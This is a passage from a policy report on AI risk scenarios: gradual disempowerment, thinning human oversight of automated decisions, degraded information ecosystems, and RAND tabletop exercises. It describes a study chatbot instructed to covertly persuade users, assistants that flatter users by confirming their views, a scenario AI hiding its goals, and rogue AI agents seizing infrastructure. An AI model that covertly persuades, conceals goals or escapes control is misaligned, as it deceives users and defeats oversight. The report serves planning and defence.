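Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, customs, art and media. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. An idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which set a loose limit on how harmful ideas could become. If AI systems created, selected and passed on much of culture, an idea could spread without benefiting people.

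Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even another company's model behave like Sydney. A pattern of behaviour can therefore pass from one AI system to another through human culture. But Sydney is poor evidence that people are losing control of culture, because people spread it themselves and AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep it from reappearing.

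*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests a more ordinary route to disempowerment. Before people compete with AI systems working alone, they will compete with colleagues who use AI. If these colleagues produce more but their work reflects their own values less than it would have without AI, employers would still prefer them. Important work could then drift away from what people care about, even with a person responsible for every piece of it.

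### Why one system may not rescue another

If AI replaced most workers, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would have enough to live on, but they would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this would shift the problem from the economy to politics without solving it. Similarly, a government that regulated AI-made culture to protect citizens would gain more control over what they see and read.

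Companies can also use money to weaken the institutions meant to restrain them. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing government policy and public attitudes to smoking, but voters eventually used the same institutions to restrict tobacco. Kulveit and colleagues say that the links between the three systems are neutral, so their argument shows that checks and balances could fail, but not that they will.

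### Owners and voters

Critics reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute the gains to those who lose their jobs. Other critics point out that few shareholders today understand the companies they own, yet those companies still mostly serve them. On this view, people could live well on dividends from firms run by AI.

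Defenders of the argument think legal rights can outlast real influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people still vote and hold office but no longer have the expertise or standing to contest AI decisions. Each time an institution bypasses its staff, it loses some of its ability to judge. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's comparison with English landowners, who started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

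The landowners are an awkward example because many of them stayed rich for generations and lost little except relative influence. The critics also seem right that legal control matters a lot. A parliament that can still order an agency to hire and train people can recover, provided somebody notices the problem in time. But ownership protects only owners, so if large shareholders kept control and everyone else lost it, the result would be power concentration.

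### Whether AI systems would warn people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the paper, objects that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI were aligned (reliably did what people wanted). It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-designed systems might do better. It also asks why governments could not deal with problems as they emerged. Others add that anyone with an honest and capable AI assistant could ask it whether people were losing control and what to do about it.

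An honest answer from an AI system might not change much. A minister could learn from the system that her staff could no longer check its work, but the finance ministry could still refuse to pay for more staff. A firm that acted on such a warning could lose customers to a rival that ignored it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. Most powerful systems would also serve companies and governments, and a system built to serve a ministry might not help citizens challenge that ministry.

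If an AI system wrongly refuses fewer benefit claims than clerks did, claimants are better off with it. The danger is that the government may be unable to undo the change if the system gets worse or the public changes its mind. A government could therefore accept much of the automation and concentrate on keeping it reversible.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also includes a guess that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence and die out as a result. Neither figure is based on a track record.

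### Can the argument be refuted?

The gradual disempowerment argument is hard to disprove because it expects prosperity at first, so good news does not count against it. It also gives no date. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of the main gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and says such accounts share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power.

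That assumption is open to doubt. In the British Transformation Economy scenario, lost jobs and falling wages reduce consumer spending enough to cancel almost all the growth expected from AI. Firms with fewer customers might spend less on AI, and unemployed voters might elect a government that restricted it. Either response could stop the process partway. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-run businesses might come to serve one another and that states might use AI to suppress unrest, but each of these is a further assumption that could be false.

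Parts of the argument can be tested, though. If labour's share of GDP fell from 60% to 40% and governments continued to fund schools and respect civil rights, the claim that people are safe only while others need them would look weaker. It would look stronger if governments that drew more of their revenue from AI companies were the first to cut school funding or restrict civil rights.

### Ten officials and 10,000 decisions

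Oversight can shrink in a single office without anyone choosing to reduce it. Suppose a welfare ministry employs ten officials who together review 200 of its AI system's decisions a day. When the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, they review 20% of them. If the ministry expands the system until it makes 10,000 a day, the same officials review 2%.

The table assumes that 1% of decisions are wrong, that officials pick cases at random, and that they spot every error they look at.

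| Each day | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Share reviewed | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 100 |
| Errors found, on average | 2 | 2 |
| Errors missed, on average | 8 | 98 |

The officials work as hard and find as many errors as before, so their monthly figures look normal, but the number of people with an uncorrected wrong decision has risen twelvefold. To keep reviewing 20% of cases, the ministry would need 100 officials. The ten officials could instead review 200 cases each a day, but in an eight-hour day they would have 2.4 minutes for each case instead of 24.

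A falling share is not always a sign of failure. The accuracy of a random sample depends mostly on its size, so 200 cases would show the ministry how often the system goes wrong about as well as before. (The estimate would typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 decisions and 0.7 with 10,000.) But the ministry would be much less able to help the people the system had wronged, and it would have few staff with experience of deciding cases compared with the amount of work they might have to take back.

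Officials could also review only the most doubtful cases. That would catch more errors, but an AI system would probably select those cases, so officials would rarely see mistakes it made with confidence.

### The Precarious Precipice scenario

Gradual disempowerment is a central risk in Precarious Precipice, the Canadian scenario in which AI stays just below human level. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a growing tension between the risks of adopting AI too little and too much. A country that adopts too little falls behind its competitors and may no longer be able to pay for its defence or hold its society together. If it adopts too much, it risks failures when AI agents interact in unexpected ways, and its people gradually stop mattering to economic and political decisions.

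No country can easily settle on a sensible level of automation by itself, because its rivals may go further. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore suggest international limits, which could cover particular uses, such as launching nuclear missiles, running critical infrastructure or providing companionship, or cap the overall level of automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be stopgaps at best, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it.

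A cap on the percentage of automated tasks would also be a crude measure. One ministry might automate 90% of its claims but have experienced staff handle every appeal and difficult case. Another might automate only half of its work, including all the appeals. The second ministry would meet a stricter cap but would have given up more control.

The Canadian recommendations partly conflict with each other. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the wide adoption of reliable AI tools among the policies likely to help in most futures. Reliable tools reduce accidents, but people also tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recognise the underlying problem, noting that systems can each obey their users and still together produce a result that nobody wants.

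The most concrete worry among participants in the Ottawa workshop was the loss of skills. One feared that, with deep automation, "human knowledge in doing it manually will be lost". The group recommended digital archives to preserve knowledge, but an archive cannot replace a team that has practised the work. It also recommended reporting AI incidents, as airlines do, which would help with accidents but miss changes that happen without an accident.

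### The British passages

In Transformation Economy, people keep the final say on strategic decisions and supervise teams of AI agents, but override the agents less and less. In Take-Off, most people can no longer contribute much through mental work, and they almost always approve AI recommendations they struggle to understand.

The Government Office for Science put both passages under job losses rather than security. Transformation Economy scores 4 out of 5 for security because its AI systems generally do what their operators intend. That makes it a better scenario than Take-Off for studying gradual disempowerment, because the hidden goals of the AI in Take-Off make it hard to tell how much of the damage comes from careless approval.

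Some of the same problems appear in Augmented Growth, the most favourable British scenario. People remain involved in most tasks, but many workers lose mental skills, depend entirely on AI to do their jobs and struggle when it fails. Requiring a person to approve each decision would not prevent this, because that person may be unable to judge whether the decision is sound.

The evidence behind the scenarios is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. New interfaces for finance increasingly let AI systems act by themselves, for instance by transferring assets, as well as read data. But in one study cited by the Government Office for Science, 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even if the AI's advice was rated higher. Only about a quarter of firms use AI. People are giving AI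 systems more freedom in some areas, but this does not yet amount to a general loss of control.

### A danger without a trigger

A tabletop exercise usually begins with an event, such as a model copying itself or a president ordering troops into cities. Gradual disempowerment has no such event, no adversary for a red team to play, and no day on which a minister must decide.

When 40 experienced caseworkers retire, a minister could reasonably save money by not replacing them, because the AI system is handling the work well. The shortage might become obvious eight years later, when a different minister needs people who can run the service by hand. Neither minister would have had to decide whether people should control the benefits system.

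The problem may be worst in armed forces, where mistakes are dangerous and rivals are quick to adopt new technology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss of control may be too subtle to detect until people have given up their authority.

Organisers could invent a trigger, such as a week-long failure of the AI system. Players would quickly discover whether anyone could still do the work. But they might buy a second AI system as a backup, which would fix the outage but leave the ministry as dependent on AI as before. An invented trigger better suits a related theory by Kasirzadeh, in which many small harms weaken society until some event causes it to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could finish without any collapse.

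Players may also behave unnaturally if they know what the exercise is about. Someone who has just read a briefing on disempowerment will probably refuse to automate a service they would automate at work.

### Exercises with several rounds

One solution is to play several rounds set years apart, for example in 2027, 2030, 2034 and 2040. In each round, players would receive a budget, a backlog of cases, an offer from an AI supplier and news of how other countries were doing. New players would replace some of the ministers each time and treat the arrangements they inherited as normal. The organisers would record how many staff could still do the work without AI. In the last round, they would ask the players to take one service back from AI.

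The exercise could be more informative with a second group, who would see only the arrangements the first group had reached by 2040 and say whether they would accept them today. If they refused, the first group had probably drifted, through a series of sensible steps, into something people would not have chosen outright. If they accepted, the automation might be worthwhile. The result would depend heavily on how severely the organisers penalised slow adopters, so the organisers would need to run the game with both mild and fierce competition.

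Governments have tried parts of this design. The four-round game at Singapore's Ministry of Manpower shows that officials can work with the format, but its subject was the labour market. Participants in the Ottawa workshop discussed gradual disempowerment, but the workshop lasted one day and all its scenarios were set in 2030. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care extended three of the British scenarios further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about them. The longer timeline gave slow changes more time to appear, but the interviewees commented on finished scenarios rather than making a series of decisions.

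### What a ministry could measure

Officials can also look for gradual disempowerment directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and their role in writing laws and policies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests studies that follow the same organisations over time. The AI Security Institute has already measured how much freedom software tools give AI systems, but its data don't show whether people could take control back.

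A single ministry could start by tracking its override rate, the share of AI recommendations that officials reject. A fall from 10% to 1% might mean either that the system had improved or that officials had stopped paying attention. To find out which, the ministry could plant known errors among the real cases, much as airport security adds images of fake weapons to baggage scans. If officials caught 18 of 20 planted errors one year and only 9 of 20 five years later, their checking had worsened.

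Skills need a separate test, because an official who approves cases competently may still be unable to decide one from scratch. Each year, the ministry could have a sample of staff handle some cases without AI and compare their accuracy and speed with earlier results. It should also count new recruits, because in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, employers in many sectors almost stop hiring beginners, so today's experts may retire with nobody trained to replace them.

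The most direct measure is whether the ministry can reverse the automation. One regional office could run without the AI system for a week each year and record how many claims it paid on time. The drill would delay some payments, so ministers would be tempted to cancel it, especially after several years without a serious failure.

These figures would be of little use unless officials acted on them. A ministry could commit in advance to pausing further automation at any office that paid fewer than half of its claims on time during the drill, until the ministry had trained more staff there. The minister would then have to choose, on a definite day, whether to keep that commitment or openly break it.

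## Degraded information ecosystems as a planning scenario

Voters can punish a minister for breaking a commitment only if they learn about it before the next election and believe it. Many protections against power concentration and gradual disempowerment depend on the public learning facts in this way. In a degraded information ecosystem, the public no longer does so reliably.

### What fails

An information ecosystem can fail in three ways. People may be unable to tell true claims from false ones. They may not know whom to trust about things they can't check themselves, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Or they may reach the right answer too late. For example, fact-checkers may need a week to show that a recording of a candidate is fake when the election is in three days.

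Disinformation, or false information spread in order to deceive, is only one cause of these failures. A government that thinks only about disinformation will look for liars and try to remove what they publish, which won't help when a chatbot gives the wrong polling date by mistake or when officials have no time to read 50,000 sincere letters. A country can also cope well with plenty of disinformation if most people check surprising claims with a trustworthy source.

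*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop. Institutions take in demands and information from citizens, turn them into decisions, and explain the decisions in a form that citizens can contest. The paper sets out seven threat models, or ways AI could break this loop, none of which requires anyone to lie. The right-hand column below gives an assumption each would undermine.

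| Threat model | How it works | Planning assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate draws on fewer ideas | Wide agreement reflects many independent judgements |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants please users by confirming their views | People will change their minds when the evidence changes |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI produces more plausible submissions than officials can read | Consultations show what the public wants |
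| Epistemic flood | Content takes much less work to produce than to check | Officials can correct a false report in time |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reliably reconstruct why an AI system made a decision | Appeals and audits will uncover errors |
| Normative centralisation | Governments buy models whose developers have already chosen their values | Elected politicians set the values that public services apply |
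| Power concentration | AI replaces citizens' work, so institutions need them less and AI companies more | Rulers have to listen to the public |

Unauditable authority, normative centralisation and power concentration are mainly about who makes decisions. The other four are about information, and better-behaved models would not necessarily prevent them. Floods and congestion can arise even if every AI output is honest and harmless. Training models to be safe and helpful also narrows the range of ideas they express, which contributes to belief homogenisation.

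The evidence for the seven is uneven. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all of them are already visible to some degree, but rely largely on individual incidents and studies of older models. They also concede that earlier fears about "filter bubbles" on social media were exaggerated, which is a reason to be cautious about claims of belief reinforcement.

### Floods, shared assistants and denial

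In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an estimated 25,000 voters received a phone call that used a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice to urge them to save their vote for November. The caller ID was that of a local Democratic official. The calls cost almost nothing to make, but investigators in several states had to trace their source.

Even a bad fake can use up a government's time. In March 2022 someone posted a crude fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. People quickly exposed it, but the Ukrainian government had to spend time refuting it in the first weeks of an invasion. When too many fakes arrive at once for platforms to review by hand, platforms rank them by signals such as watch time and repetition, which are easy to manipulate.

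AI can also speed up checking, for instance by comparing a video with earlier footage, so the gap between producing content and checking it may be smaller than Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest. But someone still has to find out what happened at the scene, and then convince the public that the check was sound.

Relying on a few AI assistants for facts can also make a society's errors harder to detect. Suppose three newspapers each get a certain kind of fact wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). If all three take the fact from the same assistant, and it is wrong 5% of the time, they will all be wrong once in 20. A reader who compares the three papers will see that they agree and be more confident than the evidence justifies.

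Such errors are also harder to correct than a newspaper's. Rival newspapers can challenge a false story, but nobody else sees what an assistant tells a user. Assistants may also adapt their answers to the user. In research from 2024 that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite, models gave less accurate answers to users who had signalled that they believed misinformation. However, an assistant that is usually right may be better than whatever its users read before. It could also explain opposing arguments in terms they find persuasive, if its developer built it to do so.

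Fakes can also discredit genuine evidence. A politician caught on a real recording can say that AI made it, and the public knows this is possible. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Public education campaigns that teach people to distrust recordings also make it easier for the guilty to dismiss real ones as fake.

### Two studies of persuasion

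Scenario writers often imagine AI changing voters' minds. Two studies from 2026 tested this in very different conditions.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

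The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and AI moved it another 4.6 points beyond that. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

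AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

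When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

Hackenburg and colleagues arranged every conversation in advance. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used a normal version, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

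Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of covert persuasion ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero. On a broader index of three questions, covert persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

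The comparison favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old. But this delay does not explain most of the difference. Among participants who had given the chatbot an opportunity to make a covert argument in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

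Covert persuasion mostly failed because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in that group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

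Velez and colleagues point out that their study could overstate or understate how persuasive a chatbot can be. They paid people to use the chatbot and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be restrained, so a company that trained a model to persuade might have a larger effect.

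### What the studies mean for scenarios

The two studies are compatible. AI is very persuasive in long political conversations, but few people have them. A scenario writer therefore has to consider both how many people AI reaches and how far it moves them. Suppose hostile agents draw 2% of voters into an open conversation that shifts their votes by 21 points. The overall result would move by 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points, which could decide a very close election but not an ordinary one. The real figure might be lower, because people who choose to discuss politics tend to have firmer views.

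Scenario writers can reasonably assume that AI can out-argue a skilled campaigner. The assumption that a company could quietly swing an election by changing its assistant's instructions looks much weaker. Writers who include persuasive agents should explain how the agents get people to talk to them for 15 minutes. They should probably also set the campaign in the last days before the vote, since most of the persuasive effect disappears within months.

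Both studies measured opinions, and one also measured donations, but neither tested whether a society could still establish facts. Widespread fakes could leave the public unsure who won an election without changing anyone's political views. The result most relevant to that danger is that participants could not recognise false claims, which suggests governments should not rely on the audience to filter them out.

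### Information in the official scenarios

In the British Slow Burn scenario, hostile states used AI agents to talk to large numbers of voters online before recent elections. The Government Office for Science does not explain how the agents held voters' attention, which the experiments suggest is the hard part. The scenario's fabricated accounts of major events need less explanation, because they can spread without a long conversation.

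Slow Burn's high security score rests partly on the judgement that defences generally keep pace with attacks. That makes sense for software, because defenders can find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. Corrections of false reports, however, usually come after the reports have spread, and some people who saw the original will never see the correction.

Officials could also develop material from two other British scenarios. In Open Frontier, AI-generated content has caused several international incidents, but the Government Office for Science gives no details. A foreign ministry could invent an incident and ask how it would convince another government within hours that a recording of its own defence minister was fake. In Take-Off, people talk to AI systems for hours a day and depend heavily on their advice, while the leading system hides its goals. If the public's assistants shared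 those goals, they could mislead people without showing them any obvious fakes.

Policy Horizons Canada's "Algorithms in the shadows" describes a more everyday scenario, in which inaccurate and confusing AI content has overrun the internet. An illustration shows a wooden sign in a forest that warns visitors not to rely on AI if they meet a bear, because wrong advice has already hurt several people. The sign says to fight back if a black bear attacks but to play dead if a grizzly does, so an assistant that confused the two could get someone killed without anyone intending to deceive.

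In Policy Horizons Canada's "Wired for connection", people let their AI agents gather and interpret information for them. It presents this mainly as a change in social life, but the change also matters in emergencies. A health ministry could ask what would happen if an agent summarised an urgent warning badly, or left it out because its owner usually ignored health news.

The Canadian security scenarios mostly leave out an "information integrity crisis". The AI Stall scenario lists deepfakes and automated disinformation among its risks, but its story describes cyber attacks, bioterrorism and autonomous weapons instead.

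This omission matters most for the Rogue ASI scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may have to shut down the internet to contain an uncontrolled superintelligence. A shutdown would also cut off the main way most people could learn why it was happening. If much of the public already thought official warnings were often fake, people might refuse to cooperate, or engineers might restore the connections. Planners could add an information crisis to the scenario to test whether the shutdown would still work.

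### When planners depend on the same channels

Officials preparing for a degraded information ecosystem may have to rely on information from that same ecosystem, unlike flood planners, who can usually trust their rain gauges.

Public consultations are one example. Suppose that 2,000 people write to a ministry about a proposed law, 1,200 in favour and 800 against. One opponent then uses AI to send another 1,000 letters, all different and reasonable. The ministry now counts 1,800 of 3,000 letters against the law, even though most of the people who wrote support it.

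Identity checks would stop this, but they would not show how much a writer knows or cares about the subject. Officials have often judged that by how careful and detailed a letter is. If everyone uses AI to write, every letter is careful and detailed, and officials can no longer judge this way.

Large numbers of submissions can disrupt government agencies even without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff off election work to find the documents. Many agencies have a legal duty to process what they receive. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that overloaded agencies may introduce fees or complicated forms, which favour people with money and time. Agencies could use AI to sort the submissions instead, but any bias in the sorting would affect whose views officials saw.

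Suggested alternatives to an open inbox include panels of randomly chosen citizens and online platforms where people vote on short statements. Both are much harder to flood, although the platforms still need a way to confirm that each participant is a real person. Panels take time to convene, so they suit a new law better than an emergency.

Intelligence analysts face a related problem when they watch foreign media for signposts, the signs that a particular scenario is beginning. If 100 websites use AI to rewrite one false report of troop movements, an analyst may see what look like 100 separate confirmations. Analysts can trace reports to their source, but this takes longer when each version is worded differently.

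A degraded information ecosystem could also limit what planners imagine. If the experts at a scenario workshop all prepare with the same AI assistant, they may all overlook the same danger. Several official scenario sets already share advisers, and sharing an assistant would further reduce the number of independent views behind them.

Public warnings have to work within minutes. After a chemical leak, officials might text residents to stay indoors while a fake message told them to leave. Residents would need a way to tell which was real, such as a local radio station or siren code they already knew. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Taiwan's government answered hoaxes with accurate, funny messages within minutes of spotting them, a strategy it called "humor over rumor". This avoided censorship, but it required staff to be ready before the hoaxes appeared, and a far larger volume of AI content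 might still overwhelm those staff.

### Exercises about disputed evidence

In 2020, before chatbots were widespread, the Alan Turing Institute published *Tackling Threats to Informed Decision-Making in Democratic Societies*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues. The report examined "epistemic security", a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, shares and assesses reliable information. It drew on workshops that analysed invented but plausible crises. It judged a society partly by whether it could act together in time, which remains a useful test.

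According to press reports, American national security officials met in December 2023 to rehearse their response to a more specific case, in which Chinese operatives made a fake video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. Such a case is difficult even if every official knows the video is fake, because a federal agency that says so publicly is helping one candidate in the middle of a campaign.

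The New Hampshire calls were easier to handle. The state attorney general's office said the next day that the voice appeared to be artificial, and Biden's staff could confirm that he had not recorded the message. The message's advice was also plainly wrong, since voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

Suppose instead that a recording appears two days before a national election. In it, an opposition leader seems to accept money from a foreign company. The leader says the recording is fake.

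Someone has to decide who may rule on whether the recording is genuine. Ministers can't rule on it credibly, because they would benefit if it were. An intelligence service may have the best analysts, but it answers to those ministers and may refuse to reveal its methods. An election commission is more independent but may lack the staff and legal authority. Broadcasters could investigate but might disagree. The parties could agree on a panel before the campaign starts, when none of them knows whom its rulings will help.

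The panel also needs a standard of evidence, and detection software alone would be a poor one. Suppose a program catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 100 of 1,000 disputed recordings are fake, it will flag 90 fakes and 45 genuine recordings, so a third of the flagged recordings would be genuine. If half of the 1,000 were fake, only about 5% of the flagged recordings would be genuine. The panel would need other evidence, such as the original file, testimony from the person who made the recording, and proof that the meeting took place.

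Time pressure makes both problems worse. The panel may be wrong if it rules within an hour, but waiting until after the vote would be too late. It could announce quickly that it has not verified the recording, publish what it knows, and say when it will report again. If it is still unsure on election morning, it has to choose between saying so and giving its best guess, and a wrong guess would make its next ruling easier to dismiss.

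An exercise should include genuine recordings as well as fakes. If every suspicious item turns out to be fake, players will learn to call everything fake, which would help a guilty politician dismiss real evidence. Organisers could give two groups the same recording and the same early evidence, but have the recording turn out to be genuine for one group and fake for the other. They would then count how often players call a genuine recording fake and, separately, how often they accept a fake as genuine.

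The organisers should also interfere with the players' own information. Players in a tabletop exercise usually receive accurate briefings, so they can discuss public confusion without experiencing it. The organisers could delay some messages, send others from false accounts and have two official sources contradict each other. At the end, they could ask the players who represented the losing party whether they accepted the panel's ruling.

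## Decision gaps found in exercises with officials

Research institutes have put officials through dozens of fictional AI crises, and the players repeatedly encountered decision gaps. Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 include all five kinds: gaps in authority, information, means, criterion and time.

### How a "Day After" exercise runs

Most of these exercises use a RAND format called the "Day After". RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier use, in which senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through a fictional information warfare crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the AI version, which takes two hours and needs 10 to 16 players, who do not have to prepare.

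The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents a department's interests but does not have to imitate the person who runs it. The session has four steps.

1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they ask questions.
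2. The players discuss their aims, consider options from their fictional staff, and recommend a course of action to the president.
3. The expert returns with later news, usually bad, and the players make a new recommendation.
4. The facilitator asks what they now think of their first recommendation. In some sessions they also work out what the government could have done before the crisis.

Players have to recommend something, so they cannot stop at saying that they need more facts. Note-takers record the judgements their advice depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they wanted ready in advance, which RAND calls playbooks. Analysts then compare notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish an after-action report. Because the note-takers are looking for what the government lacks, a session is unlikely to end with the finding that the government was well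 prepared.

Smith and colleagues chose crises because they expect American policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to develop mainly in response to specific incidents. They kept the format short so they could repeat it with many people. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out to about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

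### Not knowing who attacked

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyber attack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories.

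RAND ran this scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. One session had a single official among its 12 players, and another had only officials. The findings therefore partly reflect what analysts think officials would need.

In every session, the advice depended on who the players thought was responsible for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly threaten China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so if it guessed wrong, it could lose the partner it needed most.

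One gap was information about who was responsible for AI-enabled attacks. The players wanted the government to invest in tracing such attacks quickly, but they also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might control, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. The missing information mattered most for foreign policy, and the government could start much of the domestic response without it.

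Once the players learned that rogue AI agents were responsible, they could only guess at the agents' goals, because the agents did not communicate. The players asked for research into how such a system might think and how to talk to it.

### Switching off only the dangerous machines

Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Officials can use such a list to see that water supplies matter, but not to decide which pumping station to disconnect.

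This gap is mainly a lack of practical means. A minister could have full legal power to order a shutdown and still be unable to stop the infected machines without stopping everything else. Private companies own and operate many of these systems, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Some players wanted physical switches in the machines because the agents might control the software. They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care.

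Even a successful shutdown might do great damage, and the players had no estimates of how it would affect the public. The ways they considered to attack the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

Participants also disagreed about what to ask of the public. In two sessions, some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that people might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. Both groups agreed that the government needed a plan for public messages, but neither decided what the messages should tell people to do.

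### How much time is left

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report, describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company considers AGI.

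The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. For example, someone who takes AGI to mean a system that does well on a company's tests may see a valuable product that will take years to change the balance of power. Someone who takes it to mean a system that can rapidly improve itself may think the government has only weeks. The two could hear the same briefing and give opposite advice without realising that they meant different things by AGI.

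Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who feared falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's.

The players who wanted to move fast believed they had less time than the normal process would take, but they based that deadline on their own assumptions about AGI. They also had to judge whether the company's claim and China's schedule were technically believable. A government that cannot check such claims could bypass legal review and consultation for an emergency that does not exist, or keep to its normal timetable during a real one.

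A shared definition would settle part of this disagreement. Officials could also avoid the term AGI and ask what the system can do, how many copies the company can run, and how soon a rival could match it. They might still disagree about whether being first brings a lasting advantage, but they would not confuse that with a disagreement over definitions.

### When a problem becomes a crisis

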